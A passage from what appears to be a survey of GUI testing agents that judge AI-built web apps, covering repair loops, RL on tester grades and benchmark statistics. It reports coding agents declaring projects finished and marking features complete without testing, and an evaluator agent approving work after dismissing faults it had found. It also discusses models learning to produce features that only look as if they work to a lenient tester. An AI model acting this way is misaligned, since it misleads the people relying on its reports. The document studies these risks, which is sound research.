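Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little sign of favouring its own runs over GPT-4o's. It accepted its own failed runs at a rate 16 percentage points higher, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, judging the same two agents, showed a similar gap of 14 points. The Gemini 2.5 agent also succeeded more often than the GPT-4o agent (47% against 31%), so its failures probably looked more like successes to any judge.

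The judges in these studies read a finished recording in a new conversation, whereas a GUI testing agent usually gives its verdict at the end of the same conversation in which it chose and explained its actions. None of the studies isolates the effect of this difference, but Self-Grounded Verification's results differed between one call and two, which suggests that it could matter. An easy way to test this would be to give the screenshots and the expected result to a fresh call, without the agent's reasoning.

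Adding judges from other companies is a limited safeguard. In OSReward, a majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the three tended to be wrong about the same runs. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the runs, but there was no way to tell from the votes which one.

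## Systems that build or train against the agent's verdicts

In the studies discussed so far, the verdict came after the application was finished, so a wrong verdict changed the score but not the software. Many code-generation systems now use a testing agent while they are still building. Replit's *Agent 3 Launch* (2025) describes an agent that tests the applications it builds in a real browser and fixes the problems it finds. Pesok (2026), in *Verifying Agentic Development at Scale*, describes how engineers at Cognition have their coding agent, Devin, check its own work by operating a computer.

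When a system builds software against the agent's verdicts, a fail leads to a repair and a pass ends the work. Researchers have also used the verdicts as rewards in training, so that a model becomes more likely to write whatever the agent passes. Both uses can improve the software, but the faults that remain tend to be those the agent misses, because the system repairs the others.

### Repairing until the tester passes

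Suppose a code-generation system cannot repair a certain feature, and the tester passes broken features with probability 0.19, the rate derived earlier from labelled cases. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one pass within five attempts is

1 − 0.81⁵ ≈ 0.65

About 65% of unrepairable features would therefore get a pass. With twenty attempts, the figure would be 98.5%.

Correlated errors lower these figures. If the tester always passes the same 19% of broken features and always fails the rest, more attempts change nothing. In a more realistic mixture, 10% of broken features might always pass, perhaps because the expected result is too weak, while each of the others passes 10% of the time. The false-pass rate would still be 19% for a single attempt, but 47% after five. When DiagEval re-examined fails on unchanged applications, the false-pass rate on one labelled set rose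 from 17% to 28%. Six more independent attempts on every fail would have raised it to about 72%, though DiagEval can stop before six.

Repairs could be riskier than plain reruns, because the tester sees a different application each time. The feedback also identifies the missing evidence. If the tester reports that no confirmation appeared after submitting a form, the easiest repair is to display one, which the system can do without any intent to deceive.

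An error-prone tester can still be useful, as an example with 100 features shows. Half work at first, the tester passes 70% of working features and 19% of broken ones, and its errors are independent. Each repair fixes 30% of the broken features the tester has failed and never damages a working one. The test-and-repair loop stops after five tests.

| | After one test | After up to five tests |
|---|---|---|
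| Features that work | 50 | 75 |
| Features with a pass | 45 | 94 |
| False passes | 10 | 21 |
| Share of broken features with a pass | 19% | 83% |
| Pass rate from a fresh tester with the same error rates | 45% | 57% |

The loop makes 25 more features work, but the tester's pass rate rises twice as much, and by the end the tester has passed most of the features that are still broken. A fresh tester would give a score below the true 75%, because it would wrongly fail many working features.

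False fails do little harm in this example but can do more in practice. Liang and colleagues allowed their system up to five rounds of repair. When Qwen3.5 both wrote and tested the applications, a single clicking error during testing used up all five rounds, and the repair loop changed final scores by between −4.4 and +4.8 percentage points. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested the applications and Qwen3.5 still wrote the code, the loop raised scores by 6.8 to 9.4 points.

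### How WebGen-Agent uses the verdicts

*WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs a website in up to 20 rounds. In each round, a language model writes or edits the code, and software installs and starts the site. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scores the appearance of the front page from a screenshot and suggests improvements. Once the coding model accepts the appearance, a testing agent tests the site's functions in a single session. A model then grades that session from 1 to 5, decides whether the site passes, and suggests repairs if it fails.

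The system stops when the site passes or the rounds run out. After five consecutive rounds with errors, it returns to its best earlier version. At the end, it keeps the version with the highest functional grade, using the appearance score to break ties. This protects good versions from bad edits, but it also favours versions that the tester graded too generously.

On WebGen-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 scored 52.6% in this system, compared with 20.8% in Bolt.diy. Most of that gain did not come from the testing agent. Lu and colleagues added the parts one at a time:

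| Feedback and selection | Score on WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|
| Error messages only | 45.9% |
| With screenshots | 46.6% |
| With the testing agent | 49.9% |
| With a return to earlier versions after repeated errors | 51.2% |
| With the best version kept at the end | 52.6% |

The testing agent's feedback added 3.3 points, or about 21 of the 647 test cases. Chance could explain much of a difference that small. The last two steps, which also rely on the agent's grades, added another 2.7 points.

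Lu and colleagues also varied the maximum number of rounds. The table shows the benchmark score and how many sites finished within the limit. To finish, a site must pass the tester in the loop.

| Maximum rounds | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that finished with a pass (derived) | 0% | 43% | 65% | 84% | 92% |
| Score on WebGen-Bench | 42.4% | 47.9% | 50.2% | 52.0% | 52.6% |

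Between 6 and 20 rounds, another 27% of the sites got a pass, but the benchmark score rose by only 2.4 points. Even if all of that rise came from the newly passed sites, their scores improved by only about 9 points on average. We would expect this if later passes depend more on the tester's mistakes than on successful repairs. But differences between the two tests may also explain some of the gap, because the loop judges a whole site from one session, while the benchmark runs 4 to 11 separate tests and may wrongly fail some working features.

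One published session seems to have barely tested the requested site, a dashboard that was meant to let users filter and sort regulatory policies. The record, which may be abridged, shows the agent clicking once, scrolling down and answering YES. The written assessment nevertheless describes the agent browsing policies and using filters, and the site received 5 out of 5. The published grading prompt also seems to contain a mistake, since it tells the model to record a pass if the session reveals a flaw. The model presumably followed the intended meaning, because annotators accepted about 90% to 92% of its functional grades. But they judged the grades from the recorded sessions, so they could not count faults that the agent never reached.

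Qwen2.5-VL-32B also ran the final benchmark tests, so the system might have learned to pass that model's tests. This effect does not seem to have been large, because the result was almost the same (52.1%) when GPT-4o gave the feedback and Qwen2.5-VL-32B still did the final scoring. But the two models could make the same mistakes, and both feedback loops used the same kind of test.

### Training on the grades

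Lu and colleagues then used the grades to train smaller models. Their method is a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. The model made five attempts at each of 500 requests. Every round within an attempt earned a reward r, the sum of its appearance score and its functional grade. The training signal for that round was

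A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken over all rounds of the five attempts. Training makes the code from rounds with a positive A more likely and the code from rounds with a negative A less likely.

A round that never reaches the testing agent gets a functional grade of 0, while even the worst tested site gets 1. In one published example, a food-distribution site earned 3 for appearance and 0 for function in its first round. Its total reward doubled to 6 in the second round, although the site barely worked. The front page looked excellent and earned 5 for appearance, but the testing agent ran into a blank page, and the functional grade was 1.

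Before this training, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 700 recordings of DeepSeek-V3 building websites, which raised its score from 12.4% to 38.9%. Reinforcement learning with both rewards raised it further to 45.4%, compared with 40.4% using only the functional grades and 40.2% using only the appearance scores. The combined gain of 6.5 points is more than the sum of the separate gains, so the rewards may complement each other, though chance could also account for part of the difference.

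The researchers removed the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model so that the model could adapt more freely to the reward. This helps if the reward is accurate, but it also makes it easier for the model to learn the tester's weaknesses. One model served as the tester in both training and the final benchmark, and the human check of grades did not include the trained models' websites. The 6.5-point gain has therefore not been independently confirmed.

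Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, later ran the trained model in Bolt.diy, starting from an empty project, and it scored only 5.4% on WebGen-Bench. In the same trial, WebGen-LM-32B, which Lu and colleagues had trained for the original benchmark without using the testing agent's verdicts, fell from 38.2% to 3.3%. The first model's low score is therefore more likely to come from a heavy dependence on the training setup, which both models seem to share, than from having merely learned to satisfy the testing agent's checks.

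### Learning to diagnose and repair

Meng and colleagues' own method, WebLoop, trains one model to write a page, criticise it by reading its code, and rewrite it using the criticism. The model gets no test results when it criticises a page, so the finished system can repair a page without running it.

During training, software tests each page in a browser by carrying out prescribed actions and checking their results, with about 28 checks per task. These tests come from the same kind of graph as those in *WebRISE*, the benchmark of states and transitions described earlier. The reward for a page is

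r = 0.50 T + 0.25 Rₑ + 0.25 Rᵢ

where T is the share of transitions that pass, Rₑ the share of explicit requirements that the page meets and Rᵢ the share of implicit ones. An implicit requirement might be that a reset button really restores the starting state.

It is harder to reward criticism, since nobody can run a criticism in a browser. Meng and colleagues first score the critic's accuracy:

D = (share of broken requirements it marks as broken) + (share of working requirements it marks as working) − 1

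This is the same quantity as s − f for a testing agent, so a critic that passes everything or fails everything scores zero. After 15 training updates, the reward becomes H + 0.2 D, where H is the average improvement in the page's reward over three rewrites based on the criticism. The critic therefore learns to judge correctly before it learns to give useful advice.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B. The WebRISE scores come from the same kind of checks as the training reward, while a GUI testing agent assigns the WebGen-Bench scores.

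| | WebRISE | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 | 23.5% |
| Original model with one round of criticism and repair | 32.8 | 31.1% |
| Trained only to write pages | 36.9 | 23.0% |
| Trained with Critique-GRPO, an existing method | 34.6 | 17.6% |
| WebLoop, with one round of criticism and repair | 41.5 | 38.9% |

Training the model only to write pages raised its WebRISE score by 6.7 points but slightly lowered its WebGen-Bench score. Critique-GRPO raised the WebRISE score by 4.4 points and lowered the WebGen-Bench score by 5.9. Both methods would seem to produce a better website builder if WebRISE were the only test. The models may have learned to satisfy one kind of check, but the results may also differ because WebLoop trains on single-file pages, while WebGen-Bench asks for whole projects.

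WebLoop's own gains carry over better. It gained 11.3 points on WebRISE and 15.4 on WebGen-Bench, where a different tester gave the verdicts. About half of the WebGen-Bench gain came from adding a round of criticism and repair, which the original model could do without training. The other 7.8 points are the better estimate of what training achieved. For the larger Qwen3.5-27B, training added 4.7 points in the same comparison.

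Meng and colleagues also compared their automatic checks with human judgements on 300 cases. The checks agreed with the two reviewers 88% and 90% of the time, and the reviewers agreed with each other 92% of the time. The paper does not state which models built the sampled pages, so the comparison cannot show whether the checks remained as accurate on pages from a model trained to pass them.

### Better software or better-looking software

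An imperfect verdict can still help improve a system. If the tester passes working features more often than broken ones, making a feature work raises the expected reward. Training becomes harmful when the system can earn a pass more easily in another way, such as by displaying a success message without saving anything.

Some of the repairs in Meng and colleagues' examples clearly fixed faults that a decorative change could not have fixed. One page showed the results of a poll before the user had voted. The critic found the missing condition in the code, and the rewrite hid the results until after the vote. In another case, clearing the size limits in a file search made all 12 files disappear, and the repair restored them.

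Training could instead teach a model to produce convincing but broken features. A more direct test is needed to check this. People could try the same features on websites the model built before and after training, without knowing which sites were which or what the testing agent had decided. If the agent's false-pass rate were higher on the later sites, the model would have become better at producing faults that the agent misses. Neither the WebGen-Agent study nor the WebLoop study includes this comparison.

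The database-log checks by Lu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They imply a false-pass rate of about 12% for WebGen-Agent, compared with 8% for OpenHands and 6% for Qwen-Code. WebGen-Agent's higher rate would fit a system that has optimised what the tester can see. But TDDev, which also repairs its applications using a GUI testing agent, had the lowest rate of all, so the difference may only reflect WebGen-Agent's more finished front ends.

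It helps to keep the final tester separate from the one used during building or training. In *InteractWeb-Bench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the code-generation system writes its own test criteria, inspects its website and decides when to submit it. A separate evaluator then scores the site against a fixed list of requirements that the system did not write. This separation may be weaker in commercial benchmarks. According to ZenML, the testing agent in ViBench, Replit's benchmark, draws on the company's earlier research on self-testing. A builder developed with a similar tester might have an advantage on ViBench, even if nobody intended it.

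### Evaluator agents in product development

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* reported from the company's own work that coding agents would see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the whole project finished. They also marked features as complete without testing them end to end. The browser tool could not show the agent the browser's built-in alert windows, and features that used those windows tended to have more bugs. This kind of gap is easier to fix than a lenient judge. Playwright's documentation now describes a tool that reports such windows to the agent and lets it answer them.

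In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a system with three agents. One expands a short request into a full specification, another writes the application, and a third, the evaluator, clicks through the result and tests its server and database. Before each stage, the coding agent proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until both agree. One stage had 27 criteria. The agreement makes the tests more specific, but it also lets the coding agent influence how the evaluator will judge its work.

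The evaluator was too lenient at first. It found real faults, then decided they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that a person would have disagreed with, and changed its instructions to correct them. This took several rounds, and the evaluator still missed some bugs in less accessible features.

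In related work on visual design, the writing agent and the evaluator both received the grading criteria, which also influenced the designs in unexpected ways. A phrase in the criteria about "museum quality" pushed the designs towards a similar look. Even the first drafts, written before any feedback, were better than those from an agent without the criteria. Some of the apparent benefit of testing may therefore come from giving the writing agent the grading criteria.

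The engineer compared the three-agent system with a single agent by asking each for a program for making simple video games, then tried both programs by hand. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters did not respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a playable game, although one level had a wall too high to jump over. A person confirmed this improvement by using the software, but it comes from only one request. It also cannot be attributed to the evaluator alone, because the planning agent had written a much more detailed specification. The three-agent system cost more than 20 times as much.

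In a later test with the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the system built a music production program, and the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. A tester that checked only whether the button responded would have passed the recording feature. The engineer concluded that the evaluator was still worth its cost on work near the limit of the model's ability, but was unnecessary for tasks the model could do reliably alone.

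## Comparing two code-generation systems by pass rate

People usually read a benchmark to find out which of two systems is better and by how much. Researchers can check how much the answer depends on the testing agent by having a different agent retest the same generated applications.

### The same applications, another tester

He and colleagues did this for the full-stack tasks in *Vision2Web*, which have about 760 test cases.

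| Model that built the websites | Pass rate with GLM-4.6V as tester | Pass rate with GPT-5-Mini as tester |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 19.1% |

The order stays the same, but the gaps shrink. The gap between the first two systems falls from 20.0 points to 17.3, and the gap between the last two falls from 11.6 to 10.2, so both are about 87% of their former size. This pattern fits two testers whose individual error rates stay the same across all three systems, with GPT-5-Mini somewhat worse at telling working features from broken ones. With only three systems, the match could be luck. Preserving the order was also an easy test, since systems more than 10 points apart are hard to put in the wrong order.

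He et al. also had four models score how closely 567 pages matched the pictures the builders had received. All four ranked the same four builders in the same order, although some gave higher scores than others. On a sample of 100 pictures, the main judge's rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 with people's preferences, compared with 0.78 between one person and another. These rankings concern only appearance. For whole websites, Li et al. had found that a testing agent's scores agreed with experts' preferences on only 60.6% of pairs.

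*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people as testers of web applications. The benchmark, from the evaluation company Vals AI, has 100 written specifications for web applications. Each test is a workflow of about ten steps, such as creating an account, writing a post, commenting on it and signing out. For the comparison, three models each built the same six applications. Four models then tested all 18 builds (1,401 steps), and two people from a group of three tested each build by hand.

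| Tester | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.1% |

The human testers agreed with each other on 88.6% to 93.6% of steps, so three of the models came close to human performance. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance, probably because it failed almost everything. It cost $0.093 per workflow, against $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that it often stopped early. GPT-5.2 had done well when Rosset and colleagues used it to judge finished recordings, so the problem may have been operating the browser through this harness.

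The agreement figures combine the applications of all three builders, so they can't show whether a tester was stricter with one builder than with another, which could change the ranking. *ViBench* has the same limitation. Its tester agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 steps, and the remaining disagreements, about 11, can hardly change an overall pass rate. But if the steps came evenly from nine systems and all the disagreements fell on one of them, that system's score could be off by 9 points.

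### Changing the grader and the pass rule together

In November 2026 Vals AI regraded its saved applications without rebuilding them. *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) lists four changes: a newer model does the testing, a second model reviews every fail, the company corrected or removed faulty test steps, and a workflow now passes only if every step succeeds. Previously, 90% was enough.

Some of these changes have opposite effects on the pass rate. If a tester passes each working step with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a ten-step workflow in which everything works passes 91% of the time under the old rule and 60% under the new one. If the second model overturns four out of five false fails, the pass rate under the new rule rises to 90%. The second model reviews only fails, so like DiagEval it can't remove a false pass.

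Vals AI reports that all scores fell and attributes this to the stricter rule. Since all the changes were introduced together, the totals do not show how much each one contributed. Scores from before and after the changes are also not directly comparable. The best model scored 61.8% in March 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.5% in December, but the true improvement is probably larger than 21.7 points because the December score was measured under the stricter rule.

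### Three scores on WebGen-Bench

Lu and colleagues trained WebGen-LM-32B to build websites and reported a score of 38.2% on WebGen-Bench. Meng and colleagues later measured 3.3% for the same model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported 85.6% for their own system in *InfiniteWeb*.

| | Lu and colleagues | Meng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | WebGen-LM-32B in Bolt.diy | WebGen-LM-32B in Bolt.diy | GPT-5 in InfiniteWeb |
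| Starting point | A template that Bolt.diy imports | An empty project | A specification and page frame that the system writes first |
| Extra input | None | None | A picture of a real website as a design reference |
| Tester | WebVoyager with Qwen2.5-VL-32B | The benchmark's own test harness | "An LLM agent" |
| Test cases lost to failed starts | 0.0% | 0.2% | No separate figure |
| Score | 38.2% | 3.3% | 85.6% |

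The first two scores differ mainly because of the template. Bolt.diy normally has the model choose a technology, then imports a matching starter project as a template for the model to build on. WebGen-LM-32B was trained on 600 Bolt.diy sessions, so it had probably never had to set up a project without one. Meng and colleagues switched the template off for every model they tested, and WebGen-LM-32B scored 1.2% on functional tests, 3.8% on data display and 8.6% on visual design. Nearly all its sites still started, so the start-up figures alone would not have revealed the problem. Both scores can be right, because only one was measured with the template support the model had in training.

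The set-up behind the InfiniteWeb score differs more. The system builds websites for training GUI agents, so it deliberately makes only the functions needed for certain tasks work. It writes tests for those tasks and repairs the code until the tests pass. Zhang and colleagues write that each website comes with predefined tasks it must support. If those tasks were the benchmark's test cases, InfiniteWeb already had the test cases when it built the site.

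The comparison covered InfiniteWeb and three other builders, all running GPT-5 at high effort and all given the same picture. The prompts for the other three specified plain web pages that store their data in the browser. Such pages need no build step or server program, which removes two common causes of failure. A partial pass in this comparison meant the agent had made progress on the task, whereas in the original benchmark it means the website met part of the expected result.

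Differences between trials can greatly affect a system's pass rate. Bolt.diy scored 67.0% with GPT-5 in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, but 43.2% with GPT-6 Astra, a newer and stronger model, in the trial by Meng and colleagues.

The test cases may not have been the same either. Zhang and colleagues' category scores for Bolt.diy average 62.6% when weighted by the number of WebGen-Bench test cases in each category, below the published 67.0%. The same calculation reproduces Meng and colleagues' totals exactly. Either the InfiniteWeb trial used a different mix of tests or its researchers averaged the scores differently.

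Comparisons within that trial are safer because all three systems used the same model and pictures and were judged by the same tester. InfiniteWeb scored 85.6%, OpenAI's Codex 81.2% and Claude Code 74.3%. However, Codex and Claude Code may not have had InfiniteWeb's chance to test and repair their code against the tasks.

### The framework and the benchmark can change the winner

A framework can also help one model more than another. He et al. ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in two frameworks on the full-stack tasks and used the same tester throughout.

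| | In Claude Code | In OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.8% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 | 23.4% | 49.7% |

GPT-5 is slightly behind in one framework and far ahead in the other. Websites that failed to start explain little of this difference. In Claude Code, 85.2% of GPT-5's websites started, compared with 100% in OpenHands. If the rest had started and done as well as the others, GPT-5 would still have scored only about 27% there. A claim that one model builds better websites than another therefore needs to name the framework.

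The choice of benchmark can matter even more. Meng and colleagues tested four leading models on both WebRISE and WebGen-Bench.

| | WebRISE | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.4 | 43.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 63.8 | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.1 | 46.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7 | 55.3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 is last in one ranking and first in the other. The tasks, starting conditions and testers all differ, so we can't tell from these results which difference explains the reversal. Both rankings could be right, since writing a single page and setting up a project from scratch are different skills.

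### How unequal errors reverse an order

Even with the same tests and framework, a testing agent can favour one system if its error rates differ between the two. Equal error rates would only shrink the measured gap to s − f times the true gap, leaving the better system ahead.

Code-generation systems give the agent different things to misread, however. One may build unusual menus and slow pages, so that the agent often fails features that work. Another may produce familiar, polished pages with little behind them, so that the agent finds every button and passes features that do nothing. Here is an invented example:

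| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Features that work (p) | 60% | 50% |
| Working features that the agent passes (s) | 75% | 90% |
| Broken features that the agent passes (f) | 5% | 25% |
| Pass rate (q) | 47% | 57.5% |

System A is 10 points better, and the benchmark puts it 10.5 points behind. The observed gap splits into three parts:

q_A − q_B = (s_B − f_B)(p_A − p_B) + p_A(s_A − s_B) + (1 − p_A)(f_A − f_B)

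The first part is the true difference, shrunk as before, which puts A ahead by 6.5 points. The second part is A's additional false fails, which shift the difference 9 points in B's favor. The third is B's additional false passes, which shift it another 8 points the same way.

The formula also limits how much unequal errors can distort the comparison. The last two parts add up to a weighted average of the difference in s and the difference in f, so their sum can't exceed the larger of the two. If neither rate differs by more than 5 points between two systems, a system that leads by more than 5 points must be the better one, apart from chance, but a system that leads by only 2 points may not be.

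Differences of this size occur. The database-log checks by Lu, Ren and colleagues implied that the false-pass rates of two builders differed by about 10 points. In the original WebGen-Bench audit, the agent's scores for two models differed by 1.4 points, while human scores for the same models differed by 4.1 points.

### Correcting a pass rate

Anyone who knows s and f can work backwards from the pass rate to the share of features that work:

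p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This gives (0.47 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) = 0.60 for system A and (0.575 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.50 for system B. The correction restores the right order, with A above B.

The correction works only because it uses each system's own s and f. Suppose a researcher instead measures s and f on a mixture of both systems' applications and uses the averages, s = 0.825 and f = 0.15, for both. The corrected pass rates are then 47% for A and 63% for B. The wrong system now leads by almost 16 points instead of 10.5, and the correction makes the result look more trustworthy.

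Estimating the rates for each system takes many labelled cases. If people label 60 working and 60 broken features from system B, and its pass rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, the corrected share has a standard error of about 6.5 points. Two systems measured this way would need to differ by about 18 points before the difference was clearly more than chance. With 400 cases of each kind, which is more in total than WebGen-Bench contains, the standard error is still above 4 points. The correction is worth the effort mainly for a developer who will test the same system many times. Even then, a new version of the system may change s and f.

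It also becomes unstable when s and f are close, because the formula divides by their difference. A pass rate below f produces a negative estimate for the share of working features.

For a single comparison, a simpler method is to have people score a random sample of test cases from each system. The average human score minus the average agent score on that sample is then added to the system's pass rate. This doesn't require estimating s and f separately, and it works unchanged with partial credit.

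### How large the chance error is

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the researchers drew a new set of test cases of the same kind. For DeepSeek-R1's 27.8% on 647 cases, treating every case as an independent pass or fail, it is

√(0.278 × 0.722 / 647) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 points. Half credit lowers it slightly, to 1.7, because partial passes sit between the extremes.

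The cases are not independent, though, because they come from 101 websites, with an average of 6.4 cases per site. If a site's login fails, several of its tests may fail together. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between cases on the same site, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (6.4 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.08, and the standard error rises to 2.5 points. The 95% interval would then be about 23% to 33%.

An assumed correlation of 0.2 may be too low. Tran and colleagues calculate their standard errors from the spread between whole applications, which accounts for the clustering. GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 61.8% has a standard error of 4.7 points, more than twice the 2.2 points that 473 independent workflows would give. That implies a correlation of about 0.4. Many applications passed either all of their workflows or none, and even among the five best models, 12.8% of applications scored zero. With the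 same correlation, the standard error for DeepSeek-R1 on WebGen-Bench would be about 3.1 points.

A small lead on such benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that one system is better. GPT-5.3-Codex led Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.2 points, but the standard error of that difference is 6.4 points if the two scores are independent. On Vals AI's leaderboard for December 3, 2026, sixteen models score between 75% and 84%, and the first leads the second by 2.6 points. If workflows still cluster as strongly as they did in March, that lead is smaller than the standard error of either score.

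### Comparing the same test cases

Researchers can get more from the same data by comparing two systems case by case. Some requests are hard for every system, and in a paired comparison that shared difficulty cancels out. Suppose that of 647 cases, the agent passes 60 for system A alone and 40 for system B alone, and gives both systems the same verdict on the rest. System A leads by 20 cases, or 3.1 points. If the cases are independent, the standard error of the difference is

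√(60 + 40 − 20² / 647) / 647 ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would have given about 2.5 points, and the lead would have looked like noise.

To allow for clustering, the researcher can calculate the difference between the two systems' pass rates on each website and use the spread of those 101 differences to estimate the uncertainty in the overall difference. This requires the verdicts on individual test cases, not just the published total for each system.

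### Building again and testing again

The same system also writes a different application each time it receives the same request. Tran and colleagues measured this variation on six specifications. Each of three models built all six applications five times, and the tester judged each new build once. Separately, the tester judged one fixed set of each model's applications five times. The table gives mean scores and their standard errors.

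| Builder | Five new builds | One build, tested five times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% ± 3.5 | 37.6% ± 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% ± 4.0 | 51.3% ± 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.7% ± 5.0 | 45.7% ± 3.0 |

For all three models, rebuilding the applications changed the score more than retesting the same builds. The researchers conclude that the main rankings are sound and that only near ties need to be read with caution. Gemini's results are a reason for more caution. Its fixed set scored 18 points higher than its new builds did on average, so Gemini trails Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 8 points on the fixed sets but by 28 on the new builds. Six applications is a small sample, and a full benchmark would average out much of this variation. Still, a team with money for five runs should normally spend it on five builds instead of five tests of one build.

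The small standard errors in the right-hand column also say nothing about mistakes that the tester repeats every time.

Zhang and colleagues repeated their whole comparison three times. The standard deviation was 1.2 points for InfiniteWeb's results and 0.4 for Codex's, and the difference between the systems was statistically significant, so the lead would probably recur on these 101 requests. The repeated runs do not measure how much the systems' results vary from one request to the next, so they do not show whether the lead would hold on a different set.

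### Rules that settle close contests

Scoring rules can decide which of two similar systems ranks first. In Meng and colleagues' results, the 9-billion-parameter model trained with their method got a full pass on 31.7% of test cases and a partial pass on 14.4%. A 27-billion-parameter model without that training got 32.6% and 11.0%. Counting only full passes, the larger model leads by 0.9 points. The smaller model leads if a partial pass earns more than about a quarter of a point, and with half credit it leads by 38.9% to 38.1%. Both leads are too small to take seriously, but readers can't see how the scoring rule affected the order if a table gives only the final score.

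Leaving failed starts out of the original WebGen-Bench results would similarly have put o3-mini ahead of DeepSeek-R1. The rules for starting an application also vary. He and colleagues have the code-generation system write a start-up script, allow up to three attempts, and count the site as failed if deployment takes more than ten minutes. In *Vibe Code Bench*, an application that does not become reachable fails all its workflows. A workflow also fails if the tester runs out of time or stops without returning a result, even when the application did not cause the problem. Applications that are slow or confuse the tester therefore lose points.

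### What a report has to state

For readers to compare a pass rate with one from another report, both reports have to state:

- the model, its reasoning effort, the framework and its version, and whether the system started from a template or an empty project;
- everything the builder received besides the request, such as design pictures, required technologies or the test cases themselves;
- how many times the system built each application, and whether the score is an average or the best attempt;
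- how the application had to start, how many attempts it got, what share never started, and the score with and without those cases;
- the testing agent's model, harness, step limit and time limit, along with any access to code or logs;
- whether anyone rechecks verdicts, and if so whether that covers passes as well as fails;
- the version of the test set, the number of cases, how the score weights them, and what counts as a pass;
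- the separate rates of full passes, partial passes, fails and tests that ended without a result;
- false-pass and false-fail rates for each system under comparison, with the number of labelled cases behind them;
- a standard error that allows for several tests sharing one application, and for a claim that one system beats another, the standard error of the paired difference.

The researchers should also publish the verdict on each test case and keep the generated applications. Tran and colleagues released their applications with records of how the models built them. Anyone who doubts the tester can then run a different one on the same applications, as long as they still start.
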